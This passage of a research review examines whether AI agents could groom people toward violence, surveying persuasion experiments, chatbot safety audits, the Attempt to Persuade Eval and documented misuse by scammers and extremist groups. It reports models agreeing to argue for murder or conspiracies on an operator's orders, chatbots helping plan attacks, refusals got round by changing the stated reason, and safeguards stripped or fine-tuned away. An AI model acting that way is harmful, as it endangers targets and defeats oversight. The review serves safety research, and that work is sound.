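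The effects also fade. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again five to ten months later and found that the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Lone attackers often take months to move from grievance to attack, so one conversation is unlikely to be enough. An agent could keep renewing the effect, but these experiments tested only brief contact, and nobody knows whether a hundred conversations would change someone much more than one would.

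### Conspiracy beliefs

In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand showed that a short conversation with a language model could substantially reduce a person's belief in a conspiracy theory for at least two months. The model did this by using facts to answer the evidence each person gave for their belief. Most earlier attempts to talk people out of such theories had achieved little.

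AI can also persuade people to believe conspiracy theories. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had a model argue for or against it. The first of four experiments used a model without its safeguards. Belief rose 13.6 points when the model argued for the theory and fell 12.1 points when it argued against. People rated the model that promoted the theory as more informative and collaborative, and came away trusting AI more.

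Two findings make this less alarming. Fewer people moved 40 points or more when the model promoted a theory (7%) than when it argued against one (16%). And a second conversation that corrected the false claims left people believing the theory less than they had at the start. But that correction came immediately, from the same source, to people who were willing to hear it. A groomed target might have nobody to correct the false claims, or might already distrust anyone who tried.

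These participants were also undecided from the start, and persuading them is different from persuading a sceptic. Believing in a secret plot is also different from believing that somebody should die for it. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) measured both conspiracy belief and support for political violence. The study recruited 1,042 Americans about a week after the assassination of the political activist Charlie Kirk, all of whom suspected a conspiracy behind it. A conversation with an AI reduced that suspicion by about 7 points but had no detectable effect on support for political violence, which was already close to the bottom of the scale and had little room to fall. We can't conclude from this that an AI would fail to raise support, but the result does show that a belief linked to political violence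 can change while support for the violence stays the same.

### Does it matter if people know they are being persuaded?

Knowing that a persuader is an AI seems to make little difference to how much it changes people's opinions, even though it makes them feel less close to it. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy. Opinion moved 12.6 points among those who saw no label and 13.1 among those who saw a prominent notice that they were talking to an AI. The effect fell to 6.3 points in a third group, whose notice also disclosed what the chatbot was trying to persuade them of, how, and that it had instructions to hide this.

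Almost everyone in the unlabelled group had already realised that they were talking to a machine, so the label added little information. The experiment shows that people who know they are talking to an AI can still change their minds, but it doesn't show that finding out halfway through would have no effect. Fully explaining the AI's purpose did reduce the persuasive effect, though only by half. A target might therefore object less to learning that an agent is artificial than to learning that it has a purpose.

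### Getting people to act

Opinions are easier to study than actions, but a few recent experiments measured both. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) recruited 14,779 British adults and had AI models encourage some of them to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, people had to go to another website and enter their name and email address. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 in the second.

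Conversations that changed opinions more did not reliably produce more signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 versions of the first experiment and 0.18 across eight versions of the second. With so few versions, a moderate link could have gone undetected. But the effects were also concentrated in different groups, with opinions changing mostly among people who had not supported the petition and signatures coming mostly from those who already did.

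That second finding deserves the most attention because Islamic State's planners also worked mostly with people who already sympathised. An AI that is good at getting sympathisers to act could skip much of the work of converting people. An operator's harder task might be finding sympathisers and getting them to talk. All eight approaches compared in the second study raised the number of signatures by fairly similar amounts, and the researchers suspect that the main obstacle is getting people to engage at all.

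AI is also good at raising money. In the 2026 comparison with human experts, Hackenburg and colleagues offered participants a £1 bonus and the chance to give some of it to Save the Children. A conversation with the AI raised donations by about 21 pence per person, compared with about 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity. Four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

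The effects were less consistent when the AI had a hidden goal. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tested a Google model on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The model secretly favoured one side of a policy question, one of two investments or one of two food supplements, while a comparison group read one-sided information cards. On policy, people who talked to the model were more likely than the comparison group to agree to sign a petition, but not detectably more likely to give up part of their bonus for the cause. On investments, they were more likely to stake money. On supplements, neither measure of behaviour changed.

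In some groups, the researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear and guilt. These instructions raised the share of replies containing such tactics from 8.8% to 30.3%, but on policy topics they worked no better than giving the model the same hidden goal alone. Results in India differed from those in the other two countries on most measures, so a finding from British volunteers may not apply elsewhere.

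### From a signature to an attack

Every action in these experiments was easy, quick and respectable. Nobody risked prison, hurt anyone or had to keep up an effort for weeks. The only task that required any effort was clicking a screen up to 100 times to raise money for a campaign group. People who had talked to the AI made 2.3 more clicks on average, and the difference was no longer statistically significant when the researchers left out one of the eight petitions.

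People also seem more reluctant to act on a new belief when others might disapprove. In their last experiment, Costello and colleagues asked participants to write a social media post about their conspiracy theory and say how likely they would be to share it. Three of the four models raised belief in the theory by 16 to 23 points (the fourth mostly refused to promote it). But the share of people willing to post in its favour rose by less than 9 points with each of them, an increase that could be due to chance. The researchers suggest that people worry that spreading something false would hurt their reputation. Most people would surely hesitate far more to commit a crime.

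A charity appeal and an incitement to violence also meet different kinds of resistance. Most people given a free pound already think it would be good to help children, and the AI only has to remind them. Someone with a grievance may already want revenge, but usually has moral objections, fears and relationships that discourage violence. The persuader has to overcome these and keep them from resurfacing before the attack. A 20-point rise in petition signing can't be converted into even a very small probability of murder, because the experiments didn't measure how quickly the effect shrinks as the act becomes more serious.

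Research on ordinary volunteers also can't show whether an AI could build on a first favour the way human recruiters do. In Ukraine, handlers started people on errands and moved them on to arson and bombs. The WhatsApp experiment ended with installing a harmless app, which could be the first of many such steps.

### Why nobody can run the decisive experiment

A direct test would mean trying to make people violent. If it worked, it would endanger the participants and strangers who had never agreed to take part. A debriefing might not undo the change, and stopping the experiment in time would depend on noticing who had become dangerous. Akbulut and colleagues state the general rule that researchers cannot defensibly induce real harm in human experiments. For the same reason, Costello and colleagues did not have anyone publish the conspiracy posts they had written, and Gressel and colleagues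 did not simulate the theft of real money.

Researchers have to use substitutes. They can measure attitudes to violence, as the study after Kirk's assassination did, but far more people endorse violence than commit it. They can measure obedience to harmless requests, which shows that trust can lead to action but not how far people would go. They can also have one AI play the groomer and another play the target. This harms nobody and helps show what a model will write, but a simulated target has no family and no fear of prison. The groomer may also behave differently in a simulation. When Akbulut and colleagues replaced human participants with synthetic ones, their model used manipulative tactics more often.

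The remaining evidence comes from real events, such as police stings and past recruitment, but these lack the controlled comparison needed to tell how much the handler contributed.

### Would someone isolated and in crisis respond more strongly?

These experiments largely left out the people an operator would most want to reach. Kleinert and colleagues excluded anyone with mental health problems or in treatment for them. Gressel and colleagues screened out people in severe distress and watched the messages for signs of it. These precautions were right, but they mean the averages probably understate what could happen to some people.

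Research on companion chatbots gives some support for this. *CoMPASS* cites several studies in which people who used AI companions were lonelier on average and a subgroup became increasingly dependent. One user quoted in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) felt sad about confiding in an AI "because it feels like I have no one else". A target in that position has fewer people to ask for a second opinion and would lose more by ending the conversation.

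Sycophancy could add to the risk. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), people tried to work out a hidden rule with the help of a chatbot. An unmodified chatbot gave them examples that fitted their guess, and their confidence rose by 5.4 points. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) had 1,604 people consider a personal conflict, in some cases a real one from their own lives. An AI that took their side made them less willing to make amends. Family and friends help hold people back from violence and are among those most likely to hear of a plan, so an AI that makes quarrels harder to mend could do harm without ever mentioning violence. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested three labels on 2,610 people. The stronger labels slightly lowered trust in the AI but hardly changed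 its effect on people.

However, loneliness could lead to heavy chatbot use rather than result from it. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) randomly assigned people to different kinds of chatbot conversation for four weeks. According to a summary in *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026), the assigned conditions made no significant difference, but people who chose to use the chatbot more were lonelier and more dependent on it.

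*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) had people either chat with Replika or play word games for three weeks, partly to test whether vulnerable people are more affected. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the study found no overall effect on loneliness or relationships among its 183 participants, and the word games were more habit-forming than the chatbot. However, people who wanted company more tended to see the chatbot as more human, and those who saw it that way reported that it had more influence on how they dealt with other people.

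The averages may also overstate the effect. The volunteers, most of them paid for their attention, read what the AI wrote, stayed for a minimum number of replies and had no reason to suspect a trap. Someone in crisis may be distracted, suspicious or too chaotic to follow a conversation from one day to the next. In research cited in *CoMPASS*, some Replika users said that their chatbots had stopped them from thinking about suicide. A person with fixed, extreme beliefs may also be harder to steer towards an operator's chosen victim than an undecided volunteer is to steer on housing policy.

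Ordinary people differ in how easily an AI can persuade them, but not enormously. Costello and colleagues estimated how much more people believe a conspiracy theory when a model argues for it than when it argues against it. The difference was 17.5 points in the least persuadable quarter of participants and 39.1 in the most persuadable quarter. It was larger among people who trusted AI more and smaller among those who used it often. Age, religion and politics did not reliably affect it. These traits would be little help in identifying someone close to violence, and the study didn't look for people in crisis.

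Even a weak average effect could matter if violence comes from the extreme end of a population. Suppose readiness for violence followed a bell curve, and only people at least four standard deviations above the average, about 32 in a million, would act. Moving everyone up by a tenth of a standard deviation, a small shift by the standards of most of these experiments, would raise that to about 48 in a million, a 50% increase. But this assumes that conversation moves the most extreme people as far as everyone else, and that anyone ready enough would act. Neither assumption is likely to be quite true, and most attackers also needed an opportunity, some ability and often a trigger.

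Crises are temporary, so an experiment can miss them. It measures people on whichever days they take part, and for most volunteers those are ordinary days. An agent that stayed in touch for a year would still be there in the week when the target lost a job or a partner. The trials of four weeks or less, in which researchers watched for distress, could not show what an agent could persuade someone to do during such a crisis.

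## Will AI models refuse to take part?

An operator needs a model that will follow instructions to groom someone, but developers train most models to refuse harmful requests. Researchers test that training in two ways. In a user test, the tester poses as someone who voices violent ideas or wants help with an attack. In an operator test, the tester tells the model to influence somebody else. Remote grooming depends mainly on whether a model follows the operator's instructions, but most published tests are user tests.

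User tests still matter for this threat because a target who starts talking about hurting people is talking to the model behind the agent. A model that normally challenges such talk might do so here too, whatever the operator wants. But the model in a user test has no instructions to manipulate anyone, so a good result doesn't show that it would refuse such instructions.

### How chatbots respond to violent ideas

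*Radicalisation in Closed Loops* (Dukić, Vela and Venkataramakrishnan, 2026) describes a user test that the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which researches extremism, ran with funding from the UK AI Security Institute. Two analysts held separate conversations with each of ten chatbots about antisemitism, misogyny and hatred of migrants, and collected about 1,800 responses. They posed as someone who was curious, someone already convinced or someone who wanted to act, and sent up to ten prompts per conversation. They tried to imitate plausible users rather than break the safeguards. Both analysts then scored every response from 1 (no risk) to 5 (critical risk).

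Most of the high-risk responses came from Arya, the chatbot of Gab, a social network popular with far-right extremists. Of Arya's 180 responses, 162 were high risk, and it often added conspiracy theories that the analyst had not mentioned. The nine mainstream systems gave roughly 54 high-risk responses out of 1,620, or about one in 30. When they responded badly, they were more likely to endorse a conspiracy theory than to urge violence.

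Dukić and colleagues conclude that a model's design affected the risk more than the user's prompts did. If the people who build or configure a chatbot largely decide how it treats extremism, an operator who controls those choices can make it encourage extremism, so refusals can't be relied on to stop that operator.

The mainstream systems' average risk score also rose during conversations, from 1.6 at the start to 2.1 at the end. A score of 2 means the chatbot engages mildly with the topic without endorsing it, so the typical last response was still fairly harmless. But the conversations were only ten prompts long, which is short compared with grooming, and the study can't show whether the score would level off or keep climbing over several weeks. The chatbots also did not become noticeably more protective when the supposed user moved from curiosity toward action.

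*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) found a similar pattern in a different field. It audited nine chatbots using simulated users with various mental health problems, and found that risk typically built up over several turns. Individually supportive responses could together reinforce the thinking that made the person vulnerable. The paper also warns that making a chatbot more empathetic to reduce openly harmful responses could make users more dependent on it.

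Companion chatbots did worse in the ISD study than most general-purpose ones. Nomi accepted the user's framing without challenge in 49% of responses and Replika in 43%, compared with between 3% and 7% for ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Grok. But Google's Gemini, a general-purpose chatbot, did so in 24% of responses and the companion app Character.ai in 21%, so the label "companion" is not a reliable guide. Only Claude consistently calmed conversations down while recognising where they were heading. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all released newer models since, so these results may not hold for what they offer now.

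### Where should a chatbot draw the line?

The Christchurch Call Foundation, which grew out of the international response to the 2019 mosque attacks in New Zealand, had to decide which responses count as failures when it designed its Elevate benchmark. The foundation's Mackenzie Rice explains in an interview for *Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?* (Jankowicz, 2026) that Elevate tests 11 chatbots in two kinds of conversation. In some, the user looks for information, and the chatbot should notice the danger and hold back. In others, the user expresses a grievance, and the chatbot should avoid pushing them toward extremism.

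In the benchmark that Windeler and Rice describe in *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?*, an AI system plays the vulnerable user, with opening messages based on research into real extremists. Experts, including people who help others leave violent movements, check that the messages are realistic. A chatbot fails a conversation if most of the judges fail it. Rice told Jankowicz that the judges did not have to be unanimous because people disagree about what harm looks like at this early stage. A chatbot's failure rate therefore depends partly on who judges it, and small differences between tests may mean little.

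*Lone-Actor Terrorism In The Age Of Relational Machines*, published in *The Defence Horizon Journal*, describes a more alarming user test of a single companion platform, Ourdream AI. In September 2025, the researcher played seven kinds of extremist, each moving from a grievance through five steps to a stated intention to commit violence. The researcher played each role three times with each of three companion personalities, for a total of 63 conversations and 630 prompts. About 28% of the conversations reached the last step without active discouragement.

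This percentage represents about 18 conversations on one app. A response also counted as reinforcement if it acknowledged what the user had said without challenging it, which is much weaker than urging someone to kill. The companions tended to go along with Islamists and with accelerationists, who want to hasten the collapse of society, but pushed back against far-right users and incels (men who blame women for their lack of sexual relationships). The article suggests that the filters caught disreputable vocabulary but missed the same reasoning in more respectable language. That is plausible, but each combination of ideology and personality was tried only three times.

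Average scores also depended on which of the platform's built-in personalities the researcher chose for the companion, ranging from 0.43 to 1.81 on a scale from −1 to 5. Choosing the personality brings the experiment slightly closer to an operator test, because one person can set up a companion for someone else to talk to. In 12% of the conversations where the companion discouraged the user, it was so contemptuous that it may have reinforced the user's grievance.

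### Do chatbots help with attacks?

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, worked with CNN in late 2025 to test whether chatbots would help a would-be attacker. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* reports that the testers posed as 13-year-old boys and that eight of the ten chatbots were willing to help. On average, the chatbots helped about 75% of the time and discouraged the user 12% of the time. Claude did best, but it refused only 68% of the time, according to the technology site DIGIT. Meta AI was willing to assist in 97% of its responses and Perplexity in 100%.

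The scenarios included school shootings, political assassinations and bombings. Gizmodo noted that there were only 720 responses, or about 72 per chatbot. That sample is large enough to distinguish Claude from Perplexity but too small to rank chatbots with similar scores. IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests* reports that Google and OpenAI said their newer models were safer, and that Meta said it had taken steps to fix the problems.

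Newer tests suggest that those improvements were incomplete. *Online Harms AI Audit* (Steel, Owen and Bridgman, 2026) describes how researchers at McGill University tried to break the safeguards of four consumer chatbots in long conversations between May and June 2026. About one in three attempts produced harmful content, across a range of harms that Canada's online safety law addresses. The chatbots differed widely. Given the same request, Gemini supplied the content, Claude refused every version, Meta's chatbot blocked the conversation before it began, and ChatGPT fell in between. In November, the US government's watchdog obtained information for hypothetical attacks from four leading chatbots despite initial refusals, according to *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (IBTimes UK, 2026).

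Tech Against Terrorism, a London non-profit, ran the broadest test of this kind, covering 27 models, and summarises the results in *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026). It asked almost 2,500 questions drawn from real terrorist uses of AI and compared the answers with what a web search would easily find. About a third of the responses gave a would-be attacker something useful beyond what such a search would find. The models refused outright in 57% of responses. In another 15%, they began with a refusal but then supplied the content, so a simple count of refusals could make a model look safer than it is.

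The safeguards were also uneven. Models refused about 80% of questions about explosives but only about a third of those about some other weapons. Compliance rose from 17% to 42% when the testers changed only the stated reason for the request. Models seem to have judged requests largely by that reason, which a malicious user can lie about.

Tech Against Terrorism calls its results a conservative minimum because the testers asked single questions in English and never followed up. That description is reasonable for any one model, but the average of a third has two problems. It includes two models whose safeguards somebody had deliberately removed, which raises it, and it gives an obscure model as much weight as one with hundreds of millions of users. The average therefore doesn't measure how likely a popular chatbot is to help an attacker.

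All this concerns the last of the six stages, when a target has agreed to act but may lack the means. Even then, the information need not come from the model that befriended the target. An operator could look it up separately, as Islamic State's planners did, and pass it on. Better refusals of this sort would make the last stage harder but would not prevent the grooming.

### Will a model persuade someone on an operator's orders?

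The Attempt to Persuade Eval comes much closer to measuring the threat. It tests whether a model will try to talk someone into something harmful when told to. Researchers at several universities and the AI safety organisation FAR.AI developed it and described it in *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025). They had one AI model play the persuader and another play a person who firmly rejected the idea. A third model judged whether each message was an attempt to persuade.

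The test has 600 topics, from harmless facts to 100 statements in favour of things like murder, torture and human trafficking. It counts attempts to persuade, whether or not they work. Kowal and colleagues chose this measure partly because an argument that fails with one person may succeed with another.

OpenAI's GPT-4o, a widely used model at the time, tried to persuade on 59 of the 100 harmful topics. When asked directly for help with the same acts, it refused every time. Developers had apparently concentrated on stopping models from helping users do harm and paid less attention to stopping them from urging others to do it. This is a serious gap for grooming, because the operator asks the model to persuade a target to commit the violence.

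The exact percentages are uncertain. Three human labellers agreed with the AI judge on 77% of the messages they checked from the harmful category. When the researchers used different models as the judge and the target, GPT-4o's rate of attempted persuasion ranged from 56% to 74%, so it still tried to persuade more often than not in every version of the test.

In early 2026 the same team tested newer models. The table compares the results from both rounds for the harmful topics. The second-round results come from *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026).

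| Developer | Model in the 2025 test | Share of harmful topics with an attempt | Model in the 2026 test | Share of harmful topics with an attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 59% | GPT-5.1 | Near zero |
| Anthropic | Claude 4 Opus | About 30% | Claude Opus 4.5 | Near zero |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30–35% | Gemini 3 Pro | About 90% |

OpenAI improved less than the table suggests, because two of its other models, o3 and o4-mini, already refused almost all the harmful topics in 2025. But the results show that a company can train a leading model to refuse nearly all such instructions, and that a newer, more capable model can be worse than the one it replaces. According to *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics*, the team had told Google about its earlier findings, some of which involved behaviour that broke Google's policies.

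Gemini 3 Pro's rate also fell from about 90% to about 25% when the researchers changed how much it reasoned before answering, while GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 stayed near zero either way. Google's smaller Gemini 3 Flash did better than Gemini 3 Pro. Google has since released newer models that these figures don't cover, but the large differences between releases are a reason not to assume the latest version is safer.

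Refusals were much rarer on less obviously harmful topics. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 refused only 15% to 20% of instructions to promote conspiracy theories or argue for undermining human control of AI. In a five-week student project, Begmuratov ran the conspiracy part of the test on four open-weight models, which tried to persuade 85% to 100% of the time. Conspiracy theories can give people a grievance and someone to blame, and experiments have shown that AI can make undecided people believe them. So a model that reliably refuses to argue for murder might still carry out some of the earlier steps of grooming.

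### What do developers' own tests show?

Google has published its own operator tests. In its safety report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google found that the model was more likely than earlier models to try to manipulate people, but found no evidence that it was more effective. Kowal and colleagues dispute that reading. In Google's data, the odds that a person's opinion would flip were on average more than twice as high with Gemini 3 Pro as with Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the margins of error were too wide for the difference to be statistically significant.

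Kowal's team thinks the new model is probably more persuasive. Google's data are consistent with either an increase or no change, which suggests the test was too small. A developer that wants to reassure the public about manipulation needs to test enough participants to detect any increase.

Akbulut and colleagues later expanded on these tests, measuring how often a Google model used manipulative tactics separately from whether those tactics worked. The distinction is useful because a safeguard can reduce the use of such tactics even when nobody can safely measure whether they work. But none of the topics involved violence, so the results may be a poor guide to how a model would respond if told to encourage violence.

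There is direct evidence that results don't carry over well from one kind of manipulation to another. In *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026) tested six leading models on 13,590 scenarios in six settings, from negotiations to office-style tasks for agents. They ranked the models by how often they manipulated others in each setting. The average correlation between the rankings was 0.055, so a model's rank in one setting was almost no help in predicting its rank in another.

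The reasons for manipulation varied too. Models responded mainly to instructions and strong incentives when they stood to gain by misrepresenting what they would do later, but task difficulty mattered most when they stood to gain by misrepresenting a fact. Any single correlation is rough because only six models were ranked, but the average correlation is so close to zero that a model's good behaviour in a negotiation, for example, should not reassure anyone about grooming.

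Claude's results in the user tests look more consistent than this. It came first or near the top in the tests by ISD, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, Tech Against Terrorism and McGill. In all of those tests, however, a user openly raises something harmful. In the 2025 operator test, one Claude model refused almost all the harmful topics, while a larger one released at the same time argued for about 30% of them. A company's reputation is therefore not enough to predict how one of its models will respond to an operator.

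### Would a model stay on task for months?

A model that agrees to send one persuasive message may still be bad at grooming someone. Kowal and colleagues ran some conversations for ten turns and found that persuasion attempts became less common as the conversations went on. The models changed the subject or began to flatter the simulated person, as sycophantic models tend to. But in Gressel and colleagues' WhatsApp experiment, an AI agent followed a seven-day plan well enough to win people's trust. Models have also become much better at long tasks since 2025.

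Safeguards can also miss a long-term plan. Most of a groomer's early messages would be ordinary friendly conversation, which no developer wants a model to refuse and which is harmful only because of its purpose. The Attempt to Persuade Eval states the harmful purpose outright, so it doesn't test how a model would behave if the operator hid the purpose or the model had to infer it from weeks of messages.

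The simulated person in that test also starts out firmly opposed, whereas an operator would look for people who are already half-persuaded. If one of them began to talk about killing, a well-trained model might recognise the danger and try to calm them down, as Claude did in the ISD study. But neither the user tests nor the persuasion tests cover a model that has an operator's instructions and a target who is starting to agree.

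*AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization* (2026) includes a persistent persuader in its simulation. Researchers had one copy of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, try to move another copy toward more extreme positions, and questioned the second copy every five turns to see how its responses changed. The second copy's answers are weak evidence about people, but the first copy took on the persuader's role, even though the same model had refused nearly all the harmful topics in the 2025 persuasion test. The beliefs in the simulation were not necessarily violent, which may explain the difference, but this is another sign that a model that refuses one task may still accept a related one.

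To test the whole process, researchers could give a model an operator's instructions and a simulated target, run the conversation for the equivalent of months, and record when the model refused, drifted or intervened. Such a test would fit the recommendation in *Responding to AI Misuse by Violent Extremist and Nihilistic Actors* (Czerwinsky and Macdonald, 2026) that AI safety work should reflect how people use these models in practice.

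### What open-weight models change

People can remove refusals from open-weight models, and nobody can recall a modified model once it is in circulation. Tech Against Terrorism's tests included two models with their refusals removed, which complied with 89% and 100% of requests.

Open-weight models can be as safe as closed ones when they are released. Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, was among the safest in that benchmark, and whether a model was open or closed did not explain the results. But open-weight models are harder to control when someone sets out to misuse them. A company can correct a closed model, close a user's account or withdraw the model. A person with a copy of an open-weight model can keep using it indefinitely, even if later versions are safer. The replacement of a tested version is therefore reassuring only if the model is closed.

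Closed models can also be made to comply with harmful requests. Kowal and colleagues gave GPT-4o extra training designed to defeat its safeguards. Its refusal rate, which had ranged from 9% to 39% depending on the harmful topic, fell to 2% or less on every topic. But this kind of misuse requires the company's own systems, so the company has a chance to notice and stop it.

A determined operator can avoid the best-behaved models by using one stripped of its safeguards, so the limit on remote grooming depends on how good the available stripped models are. Designing a weapon may demand expert knowledge that only the strongest models have, but friendly conversation does not. The persuasive small model trained by Hackenburg and colleagues and the relationship-seeking model used by Kirk and colleagues were both open-weight, which suggests that an operator could do much of the work of winning trust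 without the leading companies' models.

Using an open-weight model would still have drawbacks for an operator. The largest ones need far more computing power than a home computer has, and renting that power creates a business relationship that investigators might trace. Smaller models are more likely to lose track of a long conversation or contradict an invented life story. Removing the safeguards can also damage a model's other abilities. These faults may not matter much with one trusting target, since several volunteers in the WhatsApp experiment accepted ordinary excuses for an agent's lapses. But with hundreds of targets over many months, the lapses would accumulate, and each would give someone a reason to become suspicious.

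Safeguards on closed models are still worthwhile, because not every operator is determined or technically skilled. The schoolboy who encouraged the Anzac Day plot needed only a phone and a social media account. Someone like him might try whichever chatbot was already on his phone and give up if it refused. An intelligence service or an organised fraud operation would have the staff to find or adapt another model, so refusals would do least to stop the best-funded and most experienced operators.

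## Have malicious actors used AI to groom people for violence?

As of December 2026, there is no publicly documented case in which an operator used AI to cultivate a target who then committed or attempted violence. Such a case would need an operator who wanted the violence, an AI system that conducted at least part of the relationship, and an attack or a serious attempt at one. Known cases have some of these but not all. Romance scammers use AI to hold conversations, but they want money. Russia's phone fraudsters have caused attacks, but apparently with human callers. Chatbots have encouraged or helped some attackers, but no operator is known to have directed the chatbots to do so.

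In two counts of AI-linked violence, AI served as the attacker's assistant. ICCT's *“Tell me how to make a bomb”*, published in October 2026, identifies at least eleven terrorist and extremist plots in Europe and North America since the start of 2025 that involved generative AI. In *The Handler Was the App*, Ingram, who used to lead the US State Department's work against violent extremism, writes that Tech Against Terrorism's incident tracker lists more than 30 public cases, linked to more than 70 deaths. But the ICCT team was studying how attackers prepare, so it wasn't looking for recruiters, and neither count can include recruiters nobody has discovered.

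### Romance scams

The closest well-documented operation is a fraud. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a fake dating service, which OpenAI named Date Bait, that targeted men in Indonesia and was very likely run from Cambodia. Paid advertisements led the men to an AI chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist, which asked what sort of relationship they wanted and sent them to Telegram. There, staff kept up the romance using ChatGPT and some automated replies. A "mentor" then took over and pressed each man to pay for a series of increasingly expensive tasks.

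So a chatbot made the first contact by itself, people and software shared the work of gaining trust, and a person using ChatGPT applied the pressure. The scam insiders whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed described a similar handover to senior staff once a victim trusted the operator. Date Bait still needed a workforce, with separate departments for finding targets, playing receptionists and supervising. Its Chinese-speaking supervisors used ChatGPT to communicate with their Indonesian-speaking staff.

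OpenAI thought the network was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month. The scammers' messages suggested that they held hundreds of conversations at a time and took in thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI couldn't verify this. It also had no similar scam without AI for comparison, so how much AI helped is unknown. OpenAI believed the targeted advertisements played a large part in attracting people. An operator who wanted violence could use the same bait, but would mostly attract lonely men with no inclination to hurt anyone.

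In a second scam, also probably based in Cambodia, fraudsters posed as lawyers who could recover money lost to earlier frauds. They used ChatGPT to write fake confidentiality agreements that discouraged victims from seeking outside help. A groomer would also need to keep a target from talking to anyone else, since leaks are one of the main reasons plots fail.

Scammers seem to be handing more of the conversation to AI. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) describes a romance-baiting network that used its models to translate and write comments. By that autumn, according to OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025), fraud networks were also using AI to write scripts, impersonate people and keep victims engaged. Anthropic (2025) reported a romance scam bot powered by AI models. But OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) found that most of the malicious users the company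 banned were adding AI to their existing methods rather than designing new ones around it. These reports cover only what the companies noticed and chose to publish, so they are a rough guide to the trend.

*Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a network that used ChatGPT for romance scams and to impersonate law enforcement. Russia's phone fraudsters also posed as law enforcement to get people to commit arson. A criminal group that already runs both kinds of deception would need a motive to request an attack, but few new skills.

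### Influence campaigns

Influence campaigns use AI to run many false identities at once. In March 2025 Anthropic described a commercial operation that had used its model, Claude, to coordinate more than 100 social media accounts promoting clients' political views. The operation also used Claude to decide how the accounts should engage with other users, and it reached tens of thousands of genuine accounts in many countries, according to Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Outlines How Bad Actors Abuse Its Claude AI Models* (2025). These figures don't show whether anyone came to trust the accounts or changed their mind.

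A smaller effort came closer to cultivating an individual. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts that used invented personas, some posing as Chinese immigrants, to encourage a real influencer who was criticising the United States. OpenAI thought the tactic was new. The people behind the accounts also asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage interactions across several platforms. But the influencer was already making such criticisms, and encouraging someone to continue criticising a government is much easier than getting them to attack anybody.

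The largest operation still relied heavily on people. In February 2026, OpenAI described a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who had used ChatGPT to edit progress reports on a campaign to silence the government's critics. The reports suggested that the campaign involved at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and locally run AI models. When the user asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, the model refused, but the organisation seems to have gone ahead without it. OpenAI learned much of this only because the user edited the reports with ChatGPT, so a more careful operator with local models might have gone undetected.

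AI-written text did not guarantee an audience. In a campaign linked to Russia, some posts received tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch received almost none. OpenAI thought the popularity of the accounts probably explained most of the difference.

*The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) reviews abuse reports from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic and concludes that malicious users mostly use language models to speed up existing work, including writing deceptive messages, and rarely for new kinds of attack. In January 2025, Microsoft sued members of a group called Storm-2139, which had bypassed the safeguards on Microsoft's AI service. Neves (2026) explains in *Innovation in AI-Enabled Harms* that the group sold this access to others, with instructions for making fake sexual images of celebrities. This was not a case of grooming, but it shows that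 people who can't bypass safeguards themselves can sometimes pay someone who can.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026 in seven areas, including influence operations, fraud, surveillance and weapons development, but not violent extremism. Anthropic chose its most notable and novel cases, and an attempt to use AI to groom someone for violence would surely have qualified, so the omission is slight evidence that Anthropic had not found one. But a company might not recognise the grooming, or might withhold a case that police were still investigating. Neves argues that AI companies focus their reports on cybercriminals and pay little attention to the overlap between cybercriminals and extremists.

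### How do violent groups use AI?

The most detailed evidence comes from Nigeria. Antonia Juelich, a researcher at Cambridge, conducted 57 interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram's two main factions. According to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, the interviewees described specialist units that managed paid accounts, asked chatbots questions and turned the answers into advice for commanders. Foreign jihadists, some linked to Islamic State, trained selected members between 2023 and 2025. About 30 to 50 leaders and fighters attended one session. When a chatbot refused a request, trained users could often get round the refusal or switch accounts.

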